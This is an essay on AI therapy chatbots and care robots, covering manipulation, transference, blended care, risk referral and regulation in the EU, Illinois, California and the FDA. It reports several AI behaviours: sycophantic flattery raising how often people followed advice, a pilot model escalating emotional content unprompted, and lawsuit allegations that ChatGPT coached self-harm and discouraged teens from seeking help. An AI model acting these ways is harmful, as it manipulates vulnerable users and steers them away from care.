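Influence becomes manipulation when it bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving her reasons. The evidence on whether AI influences people in this way is mixed. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model flattered them, but the overall measure of sycophancy had no clear effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This suggests that people do weigh the reasons an AI gives them, at least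 when they are well enough.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They compared a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the person's survey answers, and one with neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they judged it to be, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A single 20-minute conversation may therefore be a poor guide to months with a robot at home. In the pilot, the model also escalated the emotional content of conversations, though nobody had designed it to, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions.

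The claim that people generally obey robots more readily than they obey other people is doubtful. But Fiske and her colleagues' concern does not depend on it, because a machine that many people follow can mislead them even if a person would have been more persuasive.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law now covers the first step of the 2019 argument. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) present disclosure as a way to support informed decisions and personal autonomy.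 The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Providers need not disclose what is obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed and observant, but the woman with dementia does not fit that description. The law firm Covington reported that, under the draft guidelines, the assessment also considers vulnerable groups in the audience, and that robotic pets designed to mimic a natural bond with an animal may not count as obvious. A maker of robots like Paro would be unwise to rely on this exception.

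The duty applies only to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, so it would cover her monitoring robot if the robot chats, but not if it only collects data. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions must tell the people exposed to it, but they don't have to say what it is for. Her son would have no such duty, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

Even where the transparency rule applies, it requires notice rather than understanding or consent. According to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, the draft warned against overly intrusive disclosures because people get used to them. That is sensible for most users, but someone with dementia may have forgotten the notice by the evening and may need the reminder every day.

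Article 5 of the Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This would cover a robot that persuaded a confused patient to hand over her savings. It would probably not cover one that nudged her every day into small decisions she hadn't thought through, which is closer to what Fiske and colleagues feared. The Act's preamble also says that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment carried out to medical standards, for example with the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. Much in therapy therefore still depends on consent, which Fiske and colleagues considered very hard to secure.

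The Act's requirements on biased data and human oversight are part of its rules for high-risk systems, which may cover therapy software that needs outside assessment as a medical device. The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Until they apply, the rules will not require a company to check whether its therapy app misreads distress in some groups of patients.

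## Clinicians: the therapeutic relationship, supervision and responsibility

A patient who knows she is talking to software, and has agreed to it, may still miss something only a person can give. Fiske and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 but did not settle it. They cited a study that found that conversational agents had trouble judging a user's emotional state in live conversation, and that people were worse at sticking to online programmes for depression and anxiety without a therapist. In research on insomnia treatment, some patients missed having a human therapist.

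Software has since become much better at sounding like a therapist. *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people rated language models playing a therapist as more empathetic and helpful than human practitioners. But a program that sounds empathetic can still misjudge how ill someone is, and a patient who drops out has no therapist to let down.

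### Transference without a person

Fiske and colleagues worried that patients would transfer feelings onto a robot as they do onto a therapist, with no person there to respond to those feelings. Fiske developed this concern with Michael Holohan, a colleague at TUM, in *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person* (Holohan and Fiske, 2021). They describe a woman who gets on badly with her father and whose therapist has a similar haircut or tone of voice. Without meaning to, she starts to distrust the therapist and miss sessions. If he recognises what is happening, they can talk about it as part of the treatment, but otherwise the therapy probably stalls.

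A psychoanalyst recognises such patterns partly through his own reactions. If a patient keeps making him feel like a scolded child, that feeling is a clue to how she deals with other people. *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* grants that an AI could easily play the all-knowing figure that patients often see in their analyst, but doubts that it could handle transference, because it has no feelings of its own to draw on.

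The 2019 paper's point that such relationships are neither mutual nor symmetric applies to therapy too. A human therapist also hears about a patient's marriage and says little about his own, so the lack of symmetry can hardly be the problem. The lack of mutuality matters more, because a patient knows she can hurt a human therapist or make him worry about her between sessions.

Holohan and Fiske imagine how transference onto a chatbot might go wrong. A user feels safe because the software can't judge him. His mother judges him constantly, which hurts him, but he still sees her as an authority. Without realising why, he comes to despise the chatbot for its lack of judgement, and gives up. Holohan and Fiske ask whether a designer could get the software to notice that his change of attitude is connected to someone in his past. The scripted chatbots of 2021 could not have done this. A current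 language model might suggest the link if he had mentioned his mother, but it could easily be wrong, or bring it up when he wasn't ready to hear it.

Holohan and Fiske take their theoretical framework from Karen Barad, a scholar of science and technology who drew on the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr argued that an experimental apparatus determines what physicists can measure, so that a particle's position has meaning with an instrument that has fixed parts, and its momentum with one that has moving parts. Holohan and Fiske treat therapy as an apparatus too, made up of the therapist, the patient, the room and the weekly hour. A chatbot on a phone is always available, so there isn't really a session. Patients may also worry about being judged by the social norms built into the training data rather than by a therapist. The physics seems unnecessary to me, but they sensibly conclude that researchers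 should not assume people relate to a chatbot as they would to a therapist.

Holohan and Fiske had no study of transference in AI therapy to draw on. Their main clues were comments from participants in chatbot trials, including one who loved Woebot and hoped they would be friends forever. That is attachment, which would count as transference only if the feeling came from another relationship. Researchers could look for this by having a chatbot send the same mildly critical message to people with and without a harsh parent, then comparing their reactions.

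The 2019 paper treated transference as a risk, but Fiske and Holohan later suggest that designers might deliberately allow for useful kinds of it. A company that earns money from use has an obvious reason to encourage users' affection and smooth over their hostility, although a therapist might learn more from the hostility.

### Tool, therapist or fictional character

A 2023 article by Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel in the American Journal of Bioethics examines what kind of thing a therapy chatbot is. According to one reply, *Therapeutic conversational artificial intelligence and the acquisition of self-understanding*, they think it is more than a tool for applying techniques but less than a "digital therapist", because talking to it is profoundly different from talking to a human therapist. They would restrict it to specific functions. Sedlakova and Trachsel also fear, as Herbener and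 colleagues note, that it gives patients the illusion of a close personal connection.

Holohan, Buyx and Fiske (2023) responded in the same issue with a short commentary, *Staying Curious With Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*. Holohan later returned to curiosity in *Beyond humanism* (Holohan and Müller, 2024), which Fiske did not co-write. In it, Holohan and Müller object to the habit of treating people who bond with chatbots as deceived or deluded.

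Their main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist by turning a user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw delusional thinking in reactions like hers. Holohan and Müller doubt that such users believed a human was answering. The secretary's request doesn't show that she believed this, since anyone might want privacy from their boss while typing something personal. But a relationship with a chatbot isn't necessarily good for users just because they know it's a program.

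Sedlakova has since proposed that people think of such an AI as a fictional character, according to DIZH's *AI in psychotherapy* (2025). They can then have real feelings without a false belief, as a reader does when crying over a character in a novel. The comparison is limited because a character in a novel can't reply to the reader or give advice about medication.

J. P. Grodniewicz and Mateusz Hohol are more optimistic. In *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023), they accept that existing chatbots are not persons and probably not even agents, and that most authors see psychotherapy as primarily a relationship between people. But they think future systems might overcome the lack of a human therapist, since an artificial one could become an agent without being a person. Their argument shows that AI therapy is conceivable, but not that a bond with such an agent would help patients as a bond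 with a human therapist does.

Some patients are drawn to AI because no person is involved, and Herbener and colleagues cite better evidence of this than the 2019 paper did. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people who believed they were talking to a computer felt less afraid, worried less about the impression they made and showed more sadness than those who believed a human was involved.

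Herbener and colleagues also see a drawback. Someone who expects contempt but meets with warmth may learn that people are kinder than she feared, which therapists call a corrective emotional experience. She doesn't learn this about people if she confides only in software that she thinks can't judge anyone. Herbener and colleagues therefore suggest using chatbots to help patients with their fear of stigma until the patients are ready to see a clinician. The case for chatbots as a first step depends partly on whether many patients would then go, which is an empirical question.

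### Replacement and blended care

The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing is strongest where care is scarcest. Herbener and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of people with depression in low-income countries receive care from authorised mental health professionals, compared with 33% in high-income countries. But a chatbot would do little for people who aren't looking for help, and Herbener and colleagues add that many of those without care, especially in poorer countries, don't think they need it.

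By this estimate, two thirds of people with depression go without professional care even in rich countries, so an administrator there could also argue that a chatbot is better than nothing. Fiske and colleagues' worry that AI could become an excuse for cuts therefore applies within countries as well as between them. Holohan and Fiske add that researchers should check which patients doctors send to an AI and which to a human. One participant in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* expected economic pressure to influence adoption more than clinical usefulness would.

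Herbener and colleagues discuss stepped care as one way to use chatbots without replacing clinicians. Patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help, such as a computerised course, and move up to individual therapy or medication if it fails. A chatbot could fit on the lower steps. This works only if places are available on the higher steps. If the waiting list for a therapist is two years long, patients the chatbot doesn't help will stay with it, and the service will in effect have replaced the therapist.

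Herbener and colleagues think that fully replacing the therapist eliminates the therapeutic relationship, and they would avoid it unless nothing else is available, at least until regulation improves. One of their reasons is that a therapist who recommends a treatment with limited evidence may be failing in her duty of care. Whether she is depends on what other care the patient can get. Recommending a chatbot to someone who could see a therapist next week is hard to defend, but it may be the best a clinician can do for a patient who would otherwise get nothing.

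Herbener and colleagues also predict "responsibility gaps", in which a system acts autonomously, a patient is harmed, and nobody counts as responsible because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled what the system did. I find this less persuasive. A company may be unable to predict a particular reply, but it can foresee that some replies to suicidal people will be harmful, and it chose to release the product. Legislators can make it liable on that basis. The remedy Herbener and colleagues propose is a clear allocation of responsibility backed by law, which suggests that governments can close the gap.

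Blended care, the compromise that Fiske and colleagues found promising, keeps someone responsible and preserves the therapeutic relationship. Psychotherapists seem to like the idea. In *How professional logics shape AI implementation in mental healthcare*, they mostly accepted a chatbot as an aid within ongoing therapy but rejected it as a standalone treatment.

Herbener and colleagues count partial replacement of this kind as less risky, but find four problems with it:

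- There are no specific guidelines on how therapists should handle what a patient tells the chatbot, although confidentiality protects what she tells them directly.
- A transcript leaves out tone, posture and expression, so a therapist who reads it may miss serious distress.
- The patient may come to trust the chatbot's advice more than the therapist's, because it seems more objective or is simply more pleasant to hear. The treatment plan could fail before the therapist finds out.
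- The software records how often she uses it. If the therapist can check, she may feel watched and distrusted, and may think of herself as a patient all day long.

The problem of rival advice also arises when the therapist has not suggested a chatbot. Holohan and Fiske mention patients who start using one on their own, which can cause confusion about its role. This confusion is part of what other researchers have called a "third wheel effect". Therapists can no longer avoid the problem by declining to offer blended care. The best they can do is ask patients which chatbots they use and what advice they get.

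Surveillance is easier to limit. A clinic could let the patient decide before each session which conversations to share, and keep the usage log from the therapist. But then nobody would be watching for danger between sessions, which is one of the main arguments for supervision.

### A warning sign with nowhere to refer

Fiske and colleagues describe a case that tests the idea of extending care through software, and they leave it unresolved. A therapy chatbot detects from someone's speech that he is at higher risk of harming himself, but his area has no suitable service. He might be, for example, a farmer who lives several hours from the nearest clinic and downloaded the app himself.

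First, the software has to assess him correctly. A human therapist would weigh his words against what she knew about him, such as whether he had tried before or had just lost his farm. Fiske and colleagues doubted that a robot therapist could take such context into account. A language model can consider what he has told it, but not what he has left out or how he looks.

False alerts can outnumber correct ones because few users are in danger at any one time. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 users are in serious danger during a given month. If the software flags 90% of them and 2% of the others, it will raise 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones, and miss five people in danger. Any rare danger produces the same pattern. Sending the police to every flagged user would mostly frighten people who were safe, so a qualified person has to review each alert first.

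In ordinary therapy, if a patient threatens to harm himself or someone else, the clinician has a professional duty to inform other services, the authorities or the person at risk, and may have to break confidentiality. Herbener et al. say this takes trained judgement, often after talking to colleagues, and don't expect software to be capable of it for the foreseeable future.

The farmer found the app himself, so the company should respond to the alert, because it invited people in distress to confide in its product and is the only party that knows about the danger. If a clinic had given him the app, the clinic should respond instead. Neither can meet this obligation by having the software express concern.

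Supervision would then mean having clinicians on duty at all hours who can read the conversation, talk to the user and find out where they are, which is expensive. Staff in the Therabot trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns among about a hundred users. At that rate, a million similar users would require around 140,000 interventions. Fiske and colleagues wrote that embodied AI should "ideally" remain under professional supervision, but thought it debatable whether this should always be required.

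Supervision may also discourage honesty. Herbener and colleagues point out that patients may say less if they know the software could pass on what they tell it. The farmer might have used the app because no one was listening. The company should still tell him in advance when a person will read his messages, even if this makes some users hold back.

For apps outside the health system, Fiske and colleagues want developers to demonstrate reliable ways of assessing risk and referring people to help. Without a clinician, only the referral pathway connects a warning sign to someone who can act on it, so the pathway needs to be in place before an alert arrives.

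Applied strictly, though, the requirement would keep the app out of the places with the fewest services, where the authors expected it to do the most good. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a remote pathway, such as a crisis line with trained staff who can contact a relative or call an ambulance. If that is impossible, the developer could restrict the app to mild problems and tell users plainly that nobody will come to help in an emergency. This would only reduce the problem, because some people in danger would use the app anyway.

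### Laws, regulators and lawsuits

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring supervision. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. These professionals may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients.

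This meets the recommendation to keep AI under professional supervision and makes it harder to substitute AI for staff. But it also appears to rule out blended care in which a chatbot conducts some of the sessions, which goes further than Fiske and colleagues wanted. The Act is aimed at services offered as therapy, so someone in Chicago can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about her depression with no professional involved.

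California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, whether or not anyone calls them therapy. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and remind known minors of this at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

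The Californian law comes closest to meeting the recommendation on referral, and it partly meets the one on transparency. It would give the farmer a number to call, but it doesn't provide for supervision, because it doesn't require a clinician to read his messages or anyone to check whether he rang.

The authors' first recommendation concerns regulatory approval, which is a matter for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had not authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when its digital health advisers met to discuss them in November 2025. Its approach partly meets the recommendation, since a product intended to treat depression can need authorisation as a medical device.

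How strictly a product is reviewed depends largely on what the company says it is for. Herbener and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found only five FDA-approved mental health apps on the American market, and note that the agency is not involved with apps that don't count as medical devices. Holohan and Müller write that a companion chatbot is much easier to launch than one meant to treat mental health problems, although the two often do similar things. A company can therefore avoid the strictest review by not claiming that its product is a treatment, even if its users are just as ill.

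Fiske and colleagues warned in 2019 that regulators might address such gaps only after harm occurred. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but coordinated the suits and shared counsel.

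The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, while appearing compassionate (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends. If that is true, the software steered them away from help rather than referring them to it. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

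OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company conceded no system can be perfect, pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted industry-wide policies. The company also told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The average could be that low even if a few teenagers were using it for hours in a crisis.

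The suits themselves don't meet any of the seven recommendations. If the states win or settle, they could force OpenAI to adopt safeguards like those Fiske and colleagues wanted, but only after the alleged harm. In June, when several states had subpoenaed the company, it said that ChatGPT's safeguards direct people in difficulty to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). This is the kind of referral pathway Fiske and colleagues had in mind, but they also wanted developers to show that it was reliable, which would mean reporting how often users in danger actually reach someone.
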